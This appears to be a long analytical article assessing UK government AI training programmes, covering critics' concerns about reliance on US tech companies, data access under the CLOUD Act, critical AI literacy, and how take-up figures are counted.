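Carmi and colleagues also suggest why leading AI companies lobby for a place in schools, government services and workplaces. They write that the companies run at huge losses and are turning to advertising, which pays only with a large audience.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its "DevDay 2026 Recap". If all 10 million workers in the UK target were new to AI and took up ChatGPT, they would add less than 1% to that number. In "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it" (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July. Both companies may still be losing money, but neither seems likely to depend on a British training scheme.

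Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the programme's 25 partners. The most relevant partners are Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which make large profits from other businesses. They still stand to gain if the AI companies succeed, since Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Google and Amazon in Anthropic. But the critics' argument doesn't depend on the claim about losses, because profitable companies also want new customers, and a free course endorsed by the government is a cheap way to reach them.

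### Money, customers and skilled staff

The badged courses are free to learners, so the programme sends money abroad only when a learner or an employer later pays for a product. A British company loses out only if it sells something comparable. Hardly any British companies sell general chatbots, but in accounting software Sage competes directly with the American company Intuit, which makes QuickBooks. Both are partners in AI Skills Boost, so the government is helping to promote both a British firm and its US rival. This is a better example of the harm the critics have in mind than any they give, but neither article mentions Sage.

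The Computer Weekly article asks how more use of American tools will produce more British AI talent. It probably won't, but ministers fund other schemes for that, including Spärck scholarships for master's students in AI and, since June 2026, an £80 million package for skills in semiconductors and AI hardware. To show that the courses harm British talent, the article would need evidence that they draw people or money away from such schemes, and it gives none.

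British technology companies do struggle to grow at home, but beginners' courses have little to do with it. In November 2025 the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee warned that the UK risked becoming an "incubator economy", whose young companies move abroad as they grow and take jobs and tax receipts with them. It called for clearer leadership from government, more investment from institutions such as pension funds, and a mandatory target for departments' spending with innovative small British firms. These remedies suggest that the companies mainly lack capital and government orders.

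### What Microsoft admitted about data

The Computer Weekly article quotes Microsoft as admitting that "US authorities can compel access to data held by American cloud providers". Microsoft doesn't seem to have said this. Fudzilla, a technology news site, attributes the sentence to Mark Boost, chief executive of Civo, a British cloud company that competes with Microsoft. Boost was summarising in his own words what Microsoft had conceded.

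However, Microsoft did concede something close to this. The French Senate's *Convocation* (2025) shows that an inquiry into public procurement called Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, to a hearing on 10 June 2025. Senators asked whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the US government without French consent. According to heise online's *Not sovereign*, Carniaux replied under oath that he could not, but added that it had never happened. He said Microsoft would check each request and refuse any that was legally unfounded or too vague, but had to comply with a valid one. Microsoft would also have to ask the American authorities for permission before telling the customer.

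Under the CLOUD Act, which the US passed in 2018, a US technology company must hand over data covered by a warrant even if the data is stored in London or Paris. To get a warrant for someone's emails, an American investigator must persuade a court that there is reason to believe a specific account contains evidence of a crime. The company can object that the warrant conflicts with foreign law, but the court may reject the objection.

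The Law Society of Ireland's *Get off my cloud* corrects two common misunderstandings of the Act. The Act doesn't give American officials free access to everything in the cloud, and it applies to foreign providers with an office or subsidiary in the US as well as to American companies. A British business that left Microsoft for a British supplier with American operations might therefore still be affected by the Act, which weakens the idea that buying British is enough to keep data from American officials.

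Microsoft's *The CLOUD Act* describes such disclosures as exceptionally rare. It reports that 0.008% of all the demands for data the company receives have led it to give US law enforcement the content of a foreign business customer's data, and that none of these cases involved a public sector customer. Microsoft is an interested party, but its figures suggest that the risk to an ordinary British firm is very small. However, they cover only police and prosecutors, and US intelligence agencies can use other laws, such as the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act.

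Britain's 2019 data agreement with the US also bars each country from targeting the other's people or businesses. But the restriction applies only to requests made under the agreement, and an American court can still issue an ordinary warrant to an American company. Microsoft has promised to fight improper orders, which offers some protection, but less than the guarantee that Carniaux declined to give in Paris. *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?*, a Canadian policy paper, discusses similar promises to Canadian customers alongside that testimony.

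In March 2026 Ian Murray, a DSIT minister, told MPs that the department had made no central assessment of what the CLOUD Act meant for government data. He pointed instead to data protection law and to an existing decision that allows certain transfers of personal data to the US. That decision took the Act into account.

All of these risks come from using a service. Someone who takes a Microsoft course typically gives the company a name, an email address and a record of the lessons. An employee who pastes a patient's medical history into an American chatbot exposes far more. The risk would be the same whether a British college or an American company had taught the employee to use ChatGPT at work. A course can increase the risk by encouraging careless use, or reduce it by teaching people what to keep out of a chatbot. The CLOUD Act is therefore a good reason to care about what a course teaches,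 but it has little bearing on whether an American company should teach it.

### Losing access

Another fear is that a foreign government could cut off a service. The American sanctions on the International Criminal Court (ICC) in 2025 made this fear more concrete. The court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, lost access to a Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never suspended its services to the court, but acknowledged having been in contact with it while the sanctioned official was disconnected. Kimberley Prost, a Canadian ICC judge, reportedly lost Google and Amazon accounts after the US extended the sanctions.

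The clearest AI example came in June 2026, when the US government temporarily placed export controls on two of Anthropic's most advanced models, citing national security. In July, Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, told ministers that the US had delayed Britain's access to advanced models. This supports the critics' general concern better than any evidence they had when the two articles appeared in February, because it shows that the US government can and will decide who gets American AI models.

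Matthias Bauer, a director at the European Centre for International Political Economy, said in 2025 that he was highly sceptical that the Trump administration would use a "kill switch" to cut Europe or the UK off from US technology. If it did, workers with general skills could move to another supplier quickly, while those who knew only one company's product would need retraining, a point the critics don't discuss. On this view, sovereignty is a reason for the government to require every badged course to teach skills that work on more than one tool.

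### The case for adopting foreign tools

Ministers' best reply is that Britain has more to gain from using AI widely than from making all of it. Kendall said that in earlier waves of technology since the industrial revolution, the countries that gained most were those that adopted an invention most broadly and deeply, not only those that discovered it. Wide adoption also creates demand for further inventions, some of which British companies can supply. If this is right, withholding American tools until British ones exist would reduce the country's productivity now and might also shrink the market for British AI later.

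Narayan, the AI minister, gave MPs a more detailed version in July. He said the government wasn't trying to spend huge sums on a leading large language model because Britain had better prospects in areas such as computer vision, drug and materials discovery, and chips for inference (running a trained model). He said Britain should increase its bargaining power in three steps: secure enough of the foreign technology it needs, buy from several suppliers so that none has too much power, and build its own technology in selected areas.

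Narayan's answer also explains why the courses rely on American products. A beginner's course on AI at work is mostly about language models, and the government has decided not to compete in that part of the industry. The critics could reasonably object to that decision, but after making it, ministers could hardly base the courses on a British equivalent of ChatGPT.

The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that favours rapid AI adoption, takes a similar view. It argues that no country can be self-sufficient in AI, and that sovereignty means being able to choose deliberately how to use it. Industry figures made similar arguments in IT Brief UK's *UK launches GBP £500m sovereign AI fund amid doubts* (2026). Tarek Nseir of the consultancy Valliance called British reliance on US-controlled technology "far from a bad thing" and argued that pursuing independence was holding back companies that could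 benefit immediately. He cited OpenAI's withdrawal from Stargate UK, a data centre project, as a sign that this pursuit was a distraction, though it could equally show how easily a foreign supplier can leave.

George Tziahanas of the data company Archive360 was also wary of building everything domestically, but wanted people and companies to use several AI tools so that no single supplier could lock them in. This fits Narayan's second step and is a fair standard for judging AI Skills Boost. The programme lists courses from Google, IBM, Microsoft and Sage, which gives learners more choice than a contract with one company would, but a learner who takes a single course may still see only one company's product.

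### Which British tools could a course teach?

Kendall named Wayve, Synthesia, Isomorphic Labs and ElevenLabs as British successes. Wayve develops self-driving technology, and Isomorphic Labs, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, uses AI to discover drugs. Synthesia makes videos with artificial presenters, and ElevenLabs makes synthetic voices. A short course could include Synthesia and ElevenLabs, but neither would help a beginner much with drafting a letter or summarising a report. Forbes's April 2026 list of the 50 most promising private AI companies had 44 from the US and one, Synthesia, from the UK.

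Some of the work behind the American tools is done in the UK. Google's Gemini models come from Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London and employs many researchers there. An American company legally controls DeepMind and receives its profits, so this doesn't give the UK sovereignty, but it does bring some of the skilled work that the critics want.

Open models are another possibility. Anyone can download one and run it on computers in the UK, so no foreign company can see the data or switch the model off. The Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign, favours open-source software in government partly for this reason. But running a model takes more technical skill than opening a website, so it is an unlikely starting point for a 20-minute lesson. Some capable open models are also Chinese, as Narayan pointed out to MPs, and ministers might find those awkward to promote.

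The government could more easily have changed who taught the courses than whose technology they used. A British college or charity could show learners the same task on two or three chatbots, explain what each company does with their data, and let them choose. Such a course would still use American tools, but it wouldn't be an introduction to one company's products. British companies aren't necessarily neutral either. Sage, for example, used its free course to advertise its software. The critics have a stronger case when they ask for independent teachers than when they suggest that the courses could have avoided American technology.

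### What ministers have done since the launch

Ministers' language on sovereignty grew stronger during 2026. Kendall opened the £500 million Sovereign AI Fund at Wayve on 16 April (*Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI*, 2026). In a speech that month at RUSI, a defence think tank, she called for a "decisive shift" towards investment in the UK and said that failing to invest in British AI would betray British talent. But she defined sovereignty modestly in The European's *Britain must shape AI future*, as reducing excessive dependence and increasing resilience in key national priorities while continuing to work with foreign investors and allies.

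An AI hardware plan followed in June, with £1.1 billion of public and private investment. It includes a chance for companies to supply £400 million of specialised chips for a new public supercomputer. A government order can help a young company more than a grant, because it brings revenue and a customer the company can point to when selling to others. The Treasury's wider AI plan came in October, with Narayan's warning about relying entirely on overseas technology.

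These measures address the critics' concern about British companies far more directly than any change to the courses could, but they are small compared with the American industry. OpenAI and Anthropic had together raised $242.6 billion in venture funding by April 2026, according to Forbes. The Sovereign AI Fund is worth about 0.3% of that. The fund may help British firms succeed in particular fields, but it won't produce a rival to ChatGPT, and ministers don't claim that it will.

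Some of the support also has foreign links. The Sovereign AI Unit's partners include Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere. Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, wrote in April that some firms receiving investment or public computing power appeared to be based in Silicon Valley.

The newest measure fits the critics' argument best. On 1 December 2026 the business department announced the SME Technology Adoption Accelerator, which offers small firms discounts and free training on digital and AI tools. The UK government's *Up to 95% discounts offered through partnership to help small businesses* (2026) describes the suppliers as 17 of "Britain's leading tech and finance firms". At least nine are American: Dell, eBay, Google, Intuit, Mastercard, Microsoft, Square, Visa and Zoom. Barclays, BT and Lloyds are British, and Xero is from New Zealand. The table shows some of the suppliers'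 offers.

| Supplier | Home country | Offer to small firms |
|---|---|---|
| Intuit | US | 75% off QuickBooks for 12 months, free set-up sessions and AI training |
| Xero | New Zealand | 95% off accounting software for six months, with set-up help |
| eBay | US | Six more months of free ChatGPT Enterprise for members of its AI programme |
| Dell | US | AI workshops and a 30-day trial of Microsoft 365 |
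| Microsoft | US | Free AI coaching, security checks and 30-day plans |
| BT | UK | Half-price AI telephone receptionist for six months, and free skills training |
| Lloyds | UK | Funded AI and data apprenticeships, bootcamps and classes |

Ministers describe the scheme as building on programmes such as AI Skills Boost, and at least five companies take part in both: Barclays, BT, Google, Intuit and Microsoft. The critics had only assumed that training would lead people to the trainers' products, but in this scheme the government offers training and products together. Intuit's package, for example, combines free AI lessons with a discount on its software.

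The offers also tie firms to a supplier more closely than a beginner's course does. A firm that accepts the discount on QuickBooks or Xero will spend months entering invoices, customers and tax records, and will then face the full price or the work of moving its records elsewhere. McDougall had told MPs in July that small firms wouldn't adopt AI if they feared being tied in, and that technology companies needed to make it easier to switch between their products. The two accounting offers include help with getting started but don't mention help with leaving. Both products also compete with Sage, the British company that ministers had praised at the launch of AI Skills Boost.

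## The argument that product training displaces critical AI literacy

Carmi and colleagues argue that the courses are meant to make people "better workers and better consumers", and that a public taught this way has less say over how the country uses AI. Unlike worries about sovereignty, this objection would not fade if British firms made all the courses and chatbots.

### What the critics want people to learn

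The five writers name four things that seem to be missing from the courses: how people can use AI for their own benefit and their community's, what rights they have, how to negotiate its use in different settings, and whether to use it at all. They write that the Hub treats everyone as a producer or a consumer and leaves no room for people who would rather resist or avoid AI. The writers connect these gaps in beginner courses to democracy, because someone who hears only that AI is inevitable and that workers must learn it is unlikely to think of it as something to vote on, bargain over or turn down.

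If a call centre brings in software that monitors calls and scores staff, a worker with good operating skills can use its summaries and notice when it gets a customer's words wrong. To contest an unfair score, the worker also needs to know what data the employer holds, who can override the software and whether a union can negotiate over its use. The critics want public courses to cover this too.

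Their argument combines three claims:

- Critical content is missing from the courses.
- The public can't trust companies that sell AI to supply it.
- Company training crowds independent teaching out of funding and attention.

Each claim would need a different remedy. If the content is just missing, Skills England could add it to the benchmark. If companies can't be trusted to teach it, the government needs other teachers. If company courses take the place of something better, even an excellent one does some harm.

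### The benchmark and the open letter

Skills England's benchmark for the badged courses consists of six skills:

- writing clear instructions for AI tools
- using AI tools for routine processes and tasks
- automating work tasks with simple software
- changing an AI tool's settings to improve its results
- understanding the risks and consequences of using AI
- analysing information with AI tools

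The July 2025 open letter is mostly about other matters, but in the passage that Carmi and colleagues quote, the signatories call for "accessible and independent materials" that look beyond individual companies and tools. They also want different communities to have a range of opportunities to learn about AI critically and in context. These demands are largely about who teaches and how, so no list of skills could meet them. The February 2026 article adds the topics missing from the letter. The table compares both sets of demands with the benchmark.

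| What the critics ask for | Where they ask | Do the six skills cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Critical engagement, not only use | Letter | Partly: risks, checking outputs, spotting errors |
| Judging whether AI suits a task | Article | Partly: when to rely on AI and when on one's own judgement |
| Social and environmental effects | Article | Not named, though "consequences" could include them |
| Using AI for oneself and one's community | Article | No, the skills are for work |
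| Knowing one's rights | Article | No |
| Negotiating or refusing the use of AI | Article | No |
| A say in public decisions about AI | Article | No |
| Materials independent of companies | Letter | No rule on who makes a course, but no product named |
| Opportunities for different communities | Letter | No |

The benchmark has more critical content than either article acknowledges. Skills England wants learners to check what AI produces, recognise mistakes and decide when to trust their own judgement instead. The benchmark also mentions privacy settings. Someone who learned all this well would have part of what the critics mean by critical AI literacy.

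But inaccuracy is the only risk that the document explains. Unfair treatment, surveillance at work and job losses don't appear in it. A course maker could discuss them under "risks and consequences", or could just warn that chatbots make mistakes. Skills England counts analysing information as a "responsible and ethical" skill because it includes checking for errors, but Smith's blog post describes it as using simple AI dashboards to interpret trends in data, which is another way to use a product. So only one of the six skills is clearly critical, and a second is partly critical.

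The courses also leave little time for critical AI literacy. If the shortest one covers all six skills in under 20 minutes, each skill gets about three minutes on average. That is long enough to tell people that AI can be wrong, but hardly long enough for them to practise spotting its mistakes.

Skills England says the technical skills build confidence, which makes people "more likely to use AI in work". It doesn't suggest that some learners might sensibly choose to use AI less after a course. According to Smith, industry experts helped develop the benchmark, which builds on a framework from a report Skills England produced with Nisreen Ameen, an academic at Royal Holloway, University of London. Smith doesn't mention unions or organisations that teach AI literacy.

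The benchmark is a minimum, and companies can teach more. The outlines of Accenture's course and Sage's 30-day course include some ethics and safety, but neither mentions rights at work, negotiation or public decisions. The wider catalogue on the Hub covered some law, but the best-known example, a VinciWorks course, taught US law. Carmi and colleagues are therefore right that the benchmark leaves out rights, negotiation and public decisions, and probably right that most of the courses do too, although the scheme does teach people something about AI's faults.

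### What the government's own research recommends

On the day of the launch, the government published a research review that supports the critics on several points. *AI Skills for Life and Work* (Procter, 2026) draws on 176 publications. Procter, a professor at Warwick University and the Alan Turing Institute, finished the work in March 2025, before the programme existed. Two government departments supported the research, but the findings don't represent official policy.

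The definitions of AI literacy in the review all go beyond operating tools. One of the most widely cited, from 2020, lists the ability to "critically evaluate AI technologies" before working with AI and using it. Another framework has four parts: knowing and understanding AI, using it, evaluating and creating it, and AI ethics. But academic frameworks have their own imbalance. Only one of the 17 competencies in the framework behind the 2020 definition is about how people should use AI.

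Procter also describes a draft framework, which DSIT had put out for consultation, with separate profiles for "AI citizens" and "AI workers". Citizens should think "meaningfully and critically" about the part AI plays in their lives and work, while the worker profile is about finding ways to be more efficient and productive. DSIT already had a description of what the public should know about AI when it offered every adult a course designed for workers. This is better evidence for the complaint about "better workers" than anything in the two critical articles, although even the framework's ideal citizen is described as a "critical consumer".

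Procter also found that DSIT's draft framework didn't recognise the skills people need to protect themselves from algorithmic management, in which software assigns, monitors or assesses their work, and wrote that this "needs to be addressed". The gap matters in cases like the call centre. Algorithmic management is spreading from the gig economy to more traditional workplaces, and recent studies suggest that it may affect workers' health and wellbeing. Skills England's benchmark, which appeared ten months after Procter finished the review, doesn't address the gap.

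However, the review gives little evidence that critical courses work better. It cites an analysis of 30 articles on AI literacy in higher and adult education, which concluded that researchers still needed to establish what to teach non-experts. Another analysis of teaching for young children found that nobody had yet rigorously validated the tests of AI literacy. Without good tests, it is hard to show that any course, whoever teaches it, makes people more critical.

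The link between literacy and political influence is even less certain. In *We must act on AI literacy to protect public power*, an essay for the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, an anti-poverty charity, Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia cite a study in which a media literacy programme strengthened teenagers' intention to take part in civic life. They say they "might suppose" that teaching about AI would do the same. That is a reasonable guess, but the study measured teenagers' intentions after lessons on a different subject.

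The two writers also mention that the Home Office dropped a discriminatory algorithm and that the government reversed its decision to grade A-levels by algorithm during the Covid-19 pandemic. Both are good examples of people changing how the state uses automated decisions, but opponents won without a national AI literacy programme. The cases therefore don't show that the public needs courses before it can object, though they do show why it helps to have some people who know how to bring a legal challenge.

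### Whether companies can teach people to doubt their products

*AI training in the UK* (Montague-Hellen, 2026) compares the government's courses with the training that database companies have given library users for decades, which aimed to increase use of the product and sometimes glossed over its limitations. Montague-Hellen, who runs library services at the Francis Crick Institute, a biomedical research centre in London, thinks the AI courses likewise teach people how to use the tools but neglect whether they should use them. The comparison with a neighbouring field is informed, but it doesn't examine any particular course.

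Belshaw's *Supporting AI Literacies for Young Adults Aged 14-19* summarises a wider study of AI literacy teaching. The study drew on 40 AI literacy frameworks, interviews with 35 experts and survey data. It found a similar imbalance, with existing resources putting technical and functional skills ahead of critical evaluation. It didn't cover adults or the badged courses. Because it looked at existing resources in general, its findings suggest that commercial motives may not be the only cause. Lessons on prompts are also easier to write and assess than lessons on judgement.

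Companies also have more incentive to teach some kinds of critical content than others. Microsoft has good reason to teach people to check a chatbot's answers, because users who suffer from its mistakes may give up on the product. It has much less reason to explain when a spreadsheet or a phone call would work better than AI. And it has almost no reason to teach staff how to oppose software that their employer has bought, since the employer is the customer. The critics therefore have good reason to distrust companies' lessons on refusal and negotiation, but little reason to distrust their lessons on accuracy. The outlines from Accenture and Sage fit this pattern, but they are a small sample.

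People outside the group of critics have made similar points. In September 2025, techUK, a technology trade association that later became a partner in AI Skills Boost, published an article from the perspective of Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that advises families on technology. The article argued that society mustn't "rely solely on a handful of platforms" for impartial teaching about digital life, and that public and private bodies should provide it together (techUK, 2025).

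Another argument for critical teaching, which doesn't depend on distrust of companies, is that skills in using particular AI tools may date quickly. Montague-Hellen points out that AI tools are becoming so easy to use that most people no longer need complicated prompts. If so, lessons on writing prompts will lose their value sooner than lessons on judging the results. Procter quotes an estimate that the average skill now lasts only two and a half years, and warns that easy-to-use chatbots can hide risks from unwary users. A programme that runs until 2030 would get more lasting value from teaching people to evaluate AI output.

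Montague-Hellen is less fair in suggesting that the government's research treats distrust as something for training to correct. Procter does worry that low trust could slow the growth of the AI economy, but also wants people to be able to understand explanations of AI systems' behaviour and to assess online information critically.

### Five years of requests to government

Calls for this kind of teaching go back at least to January 2021, when the AI Council, a group of experts, advised the government on a national strategy in its *AI Roadmap*. The council wanted every child to leave school knowing "what questions to ask, what risks to look out for". For adults, it proposed an Online Academy for AI, which would offer accredited beginners' material and help connect local discussions with the public about new uses of AI. *AI Council AI Roadmap* (2021), a summary by the law firm Clifford Chance,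 describes the wider goal as AI and data literacy for everyone, so that people understand the risks and the rewards.

The AI Skills Hub resembles half of that academy, with beginners' courses, a badge and a catalogue, but it has nothing like the public discussions. The Computer Weekly article is right that the council wanted more than practical skills. But the council also wanted people to become confident users of AI products, so its plan was closer to the government's than the article implies.

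The government published its National AI Strategy later in 2021. According to Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia, it left out all of the council's recommendations on public AI literacy. Procter's account is consistent with this, since it describes a strategy focused on universities and post-school training, such as short intensive "bootcamps".

The July 2025 letter responded to Starmer's announcement of the industry partnership the month before. Davies explains in *Open Letter to the UK Government* that the text drew on a meeting of the Charity AI Taskforce and on a network of civil society groups working on data and AI. The letter went to Starmer, the technology secretary Peter Kyle and the education secretary Bridget Phillipson on behalf of 70 academics, campaigners and community members.

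Clark (2025), then minister for AI and digital government, replied on 28 August and conceded much of the argument. Clark agreed that preparing the country for AI "requires more than technical training" and that people need inclusive, accessible and independent opportunities to learn. Clark also wrote that DSIT was "actively exploring" how to expand independent teaching, including models from civil society and universities, and that officials would be in touch to arrange a meeting.

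No meeting took place, and the critics give two accounts of why. The ten Computer Weekly writers say that DSIT and the education department initially agreed to meet but "the offer was rescinded", which suggests that the withdrawal was deliberate. In *Response to Open Letter on Prioritising AI Literacy for All Citizens*, Davies (2025), one of the ten, reports only a brief e-mail from the education department and warns that ministerial reshuffles might delay a meeting. In a post after the Hub's launch, Davies writes that reshuffles did intervene and that, although the group chased DSIT, "no meeting was arranged".

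Davies's version is more likely to be accurate. Clark addressed the reply to Davies, who wrote about it within weeks, and by then both Kyle and Clark had left their posts. Davies's version is also less damaging to the government, since it describes neglect rather than a change of mind. Still, five months after a minister had written to welcome independent teaching, DSIT launched a national programme that relied on companies for its courses, without meeting the people it had promised to consult.

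The group drafted a new letter in February 2026 and asked for signatures through We and AI, Duarte's organisation. They changed the title's call for AI literacy for all "citizens" to one for all "people". Carmi and colleagues describe the letter's main request as support for comprehensive, critical programmes run with local UK organisations. No official reply has been found.

### Whether company training crowds out other teaching

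Neither article cites a study that measures whether company courses displace critical teaching, and no such study has been found. Researchers could give similar groups of adults either a company's course or an independent one, then check whether they spot errors, know their rights and go on to learn more. To find out whether funding had moved, they would need to compare grants for community teaching before and after the programme began. Without such research, the only evidence is the order of events and what officials wrote.

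The order of events counts against the critics. Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia themselves write that people came to rely on technology companies' teaching material because there was no national literacy programme. On this account, the government had neglected public teaching before the companies provided theirs. There was no national programme for AI Skills Boost to displace, though it could still make it harder for independent teaching to grow.

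There is also little evidence that the government diverted money from existing literacy work. The companies supply the badged courses, and the money they spend on them was never available to charities. The funding for PwC's Hub contract came from a scheme for businesses, not from a public education budget. Carmi and colleagues object that public money isn't going to local and community groups that have taught literacy for years. Ministers may have chosen poorly, but that doesn't show that those groups lost anything. To show a loss, the critics would need to name a grant that the government cut or a plan that it dropped.

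The claim about attention is more plausible. When the signatories asked for public education, Clark pointed to scholarships and conversion courses, which train specialists, and to £187 million of spending on digital skills. This suggests that ministers thought skills spending at least partly met the request, although public education is a different thing. The target of training 10 million workers could reinforce that view. If officials judge progress by completed courses, a 20-minute video counts as much as a ten-week class in a library and costs far less to provide.

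The badge could have a similar effect on employers. A manager whose staff all have it may conclude that they need no further training. The courses are much less likely to use up learners' own time, since anyone who spends 20 minutes on one still has plenty left for another.

Carmi and colleagues also write that the focus on practical skills undermines work on digital inclusion and an inquiry into media literacy, but they don't explain how. Learning to use a chatbot might just as easily make someone more interested in a class on spotting false information.

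### The case for starting with basic skills

Supporters of the programme can reply that people need basic skills before they can learn to assess AI critically. techUK welcomed AI Skills Boost because the trade body had long wanted better use of existing training, which businesses already offer in many forms. The CBI said there was a very strong case for sustained government support for AI literacy among all workers. Procter's review also gives some reason to begin with simple material. It cites a 2024 Lloyds survey in which 52% of working-age adults couldn't do all 20 tasks on the UK's list of essential digital skills for work. Starting with a course on the politics of AI could discourage someone who struggles with basic software.

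However, the research doesn't clearly support the order that Skills England chose. One framework in Procter's review arranges AI literacy in levels that learners must master in turn: first knowing and understanding AI, then using it, and later evaluating it. None of the six benchmark skills requires people to know what AI is or how it works, so the benchmark in effect starts on the second level. People also learn by trying things. An hour of watching a chatbot invent facts may teach more about its limits than a lecture on machine learning, but only if the lesson draws attention to the mistakes.

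Ministers can also argue that many adults encounter AI at work, and that a programme has to start somewhere. The UK government described the courses from the outset as practical training for work, and in its press release it pointed people who wanted broader digital skills to a separate campaign, Skills for Life, with thousands of free or subsidised courses. This answers the complaint about community and private life reasonably well, but not the complaint about rights, because work is where people face software that monitors them and where they have unions and employment law to help them respond.

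The last reply is that workers do have a voice in the government's plans. At the launch, the government also created the AI and the Future of Work Unit, which studies how AI affects jobs and advises ministers on when to act. Its expert panel includes the economists Daniel Susskind and Diane Coyle, Abigail Gilbert of the Institute for the Future of Work, Naomi Weir of the CBI and Mike Clancy, leader of the trade union Prospect. Carmi and colleagues complain that the government claimed input from experts and unions but "never really mentions which ones". The press release does name them, but as advisers to the unit, and it doesn't say they helped design the courses.

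The panel therefore gives unions and academics a real channel, but no control over what the courses teach. In the press release, Clancy took a position close to the critics', saying that workers can benefit from AI only if employers and government prepare people for change and give the workforce "a real voice in the process". The panel can speak for workers nationally, but the call-centre employee still needs to know how to raise a problem with a manager. The government could ask the panel to propose a short lesson on rights at work for every badged course.

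### Public teaching in practice

The critics' favourite precedent is Elements of AI, a free online course from Finland. Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia write that the University of Helsinki developed it in 2019 to teach the basics of AI to 1% of EU citizens. That was about five million people at the time, half the number the UK now hopes to reach. The course teaches the technology itself rather than one company's products, so it provides the understanding that the British benchmark leaves out. It shows that a university can set out to teach on a national scale or beyond, but a course on the basics of AI doesn't necessarily tell people about their rights.

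A Scottish course is closer to the critics' own ideas. We and AI worked with the Scottish Government, which had promised to improve public understanding of how AI already affects people's lives, on *Living with AI*, a free online course written for the average reading age in Scotland. Duarte is not a neutral judge of We and AI's work, and the essay gives no figures on how many people took the course or what they learned. But the course does show that a government in the UK can commission this sort of teaching from a charity.

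Public libraries could teach critical AI literacy in person. Eichler reported in July 2026 that Libraries Connected, which represents library services, had asked Narayan for better national coordination, steady local investment, help for people dealing with misinformation, and training for library staff. The Information Literacy Group's *AI Literacy & the criticality of Public Libraries* also describes a role for libraries, which already serve as community hubs. Montague-Hellen adds that librarians needn't treat AI as a new subject, because they already teach people to question their sources. These are mostly proposals, and staff would need time and money to carry them out.

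The government has options other than the large technology companies. *Skills in the Age of AI*, the report of an inquiry led by the cross-party think tank Policy Connect, has a section on making full use of AI lessons the government has already developed. The training projects in Barnsley are another option. In February, Carmi and colleagues dismissed the plan to make Barnsley the country's first "Tech Town" as based on a belief that technology can solve social problems. By November, the town had four small, locally run training projects for groups including care workers, builders and women returning to employment.

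The projects are much closer to the local teaching the critics had asked for, though the government presents them as practical training rather than education about rights. A care worker in a small class can at least ask whether it is right to put a patient's details into a chatbot, which is harder during a 20-minute video. The projects' funding is about a fifth of the value of PwC's original contract.

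An American project comes closest to what Carmi and colleagues want. On 9 February, the day before their article appeared, the research institute Data & Society announced an "AI Civics" programme in *Building Civic Strength for an AI Era* (2026). The institute treats AI as a part of civic life in which people have rights, responsibilities and ways to act together. It also notes that there is little agreement on what AI literacy means. This lack of agreement contributes to the British dispute, in which Skills England and the critics both say they want people to use AI responsibly but disagree about how much that involves.

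Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act imposes a legal duty concerning AI literacy on providers, which supply AI systems, and deployers, which use them at work. *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a guide by the law firm Lewis Silkin, explains that an amendment relaxed this duty on 27 July. Organisations must now take measures to support AI literacy among their staff and others who operate AI for them, but they no longer have to guarantee that each person reaches a sufficient level. *EU AI Act* (2026), from the German learning platform AI Campus, says the European Commission and member states must help by providing practical examples, and an AI Board will draw up recommendations and common objectives.

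The EU AI Act defines AI literacy more broadly than Skills England does. *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, quotes the Act's definition, which covers the people AI affects as well as those who use it, and mentions their rights and the harm AI can cause. The duty to support literacy is narrower, though. For example, an employer must help a recruiter who uses AI to sort applications, but not the applicants. An employer could also probably meet the duty with a course from Microsoft or Google, so the law doesn't guarantee independent teaching either.

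Some European critics want the EU to do more for the general public. *AI literacy is not a luxury*, a paper from the Brussels think tank the European Policy Centre, argues that enforcing rules after something has gone wrong can't replace public understanding of what AI can do "and what to refuse". It also reports that nearly half of the EU's population lacks basic digital skills, so European governments, like British ministers, must choose what to teach first.

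## What the official figures on take-up and benefits show

### How the partners counted a million courses

At the launch, ministers' main evidence of take-up was that people had completed 1,001,147 AI courses since June 2025. The 11 founding partners, not DSIT, counted these. They sent in their totals in January 2026, and the UK government described them as "self-reported calculations" in a footnote to its press release. Ministers had planned from the start to follow progress in regular meetings with the companies, according to a UK government announcement of June 2025.

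According to DSIT's explainer on the programme, the total includes every AI course the partners delivered, from beginner introductions to advanced training in data science and machine learning engineering. The learners were the partners' customers, clients and platform users, as well as their own employees. DSIT also counted courses from One Big Thing, a training scheme for civil servants.

In the official figures, an Amazon engineer who finished an advanced internal course counts the same as a shopkeeper who spent 20 minutes learning to write prompts. Ministers had people like the shopkeeper in mind when they offered training to every adult, but nobody outside DSIT and the companies knows how many of the first million were like that. The department refuses to publish figures for individual partners or courses, citing "commercial sensitivity". The badge didn't exist until launch day, so it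 played no part in the first million.

Ministers' descriptions of the number have become less precise. In April 2026 Narayan told MPs in a written answer that the programme had delivered more than a million free courses to workers. But the explainer doesn't describe all the courses as free, and a company's "platform users" could include students and pensioners.

### Courses and people

The target is 10 million workers, but the government reports progress in courses, and the latest total is 1.7 million. DSIT hasn't published the average number of courses per learner, so this total can't be converted into a number of workers. The programme would have reached 17% of its target if each learner took one course, 8.5% if each took two, and 3.4% if each took five.

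Singapore publishes figures for both people and course places. In *Take-Up Rate of Skillsfuture-Supported AI-Related Training Course* (2026), its Ministry of Education reported that just over 105,000 people had taken 137,000 places on AI courses, or about 1.3 each. At that rate, 1.7 million British completions would mean about 1.3 million people. The British average could easily be higher because some of the courses are so short.

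The figures may also count some people twice, because someone who takes both a Google course and a Microsoft course appears in both companies' totals. DSIT hasn't explained whether it removes these duplicates. In May 2026 an MP asked how the department tracked the number of individuals who had taken courses. The reply, published by UK Parliament on 5 June, gave neither a method nor a number of individuals. A similar question in April went unanswered because the parliamentary session was ending, according to UK Parliament.

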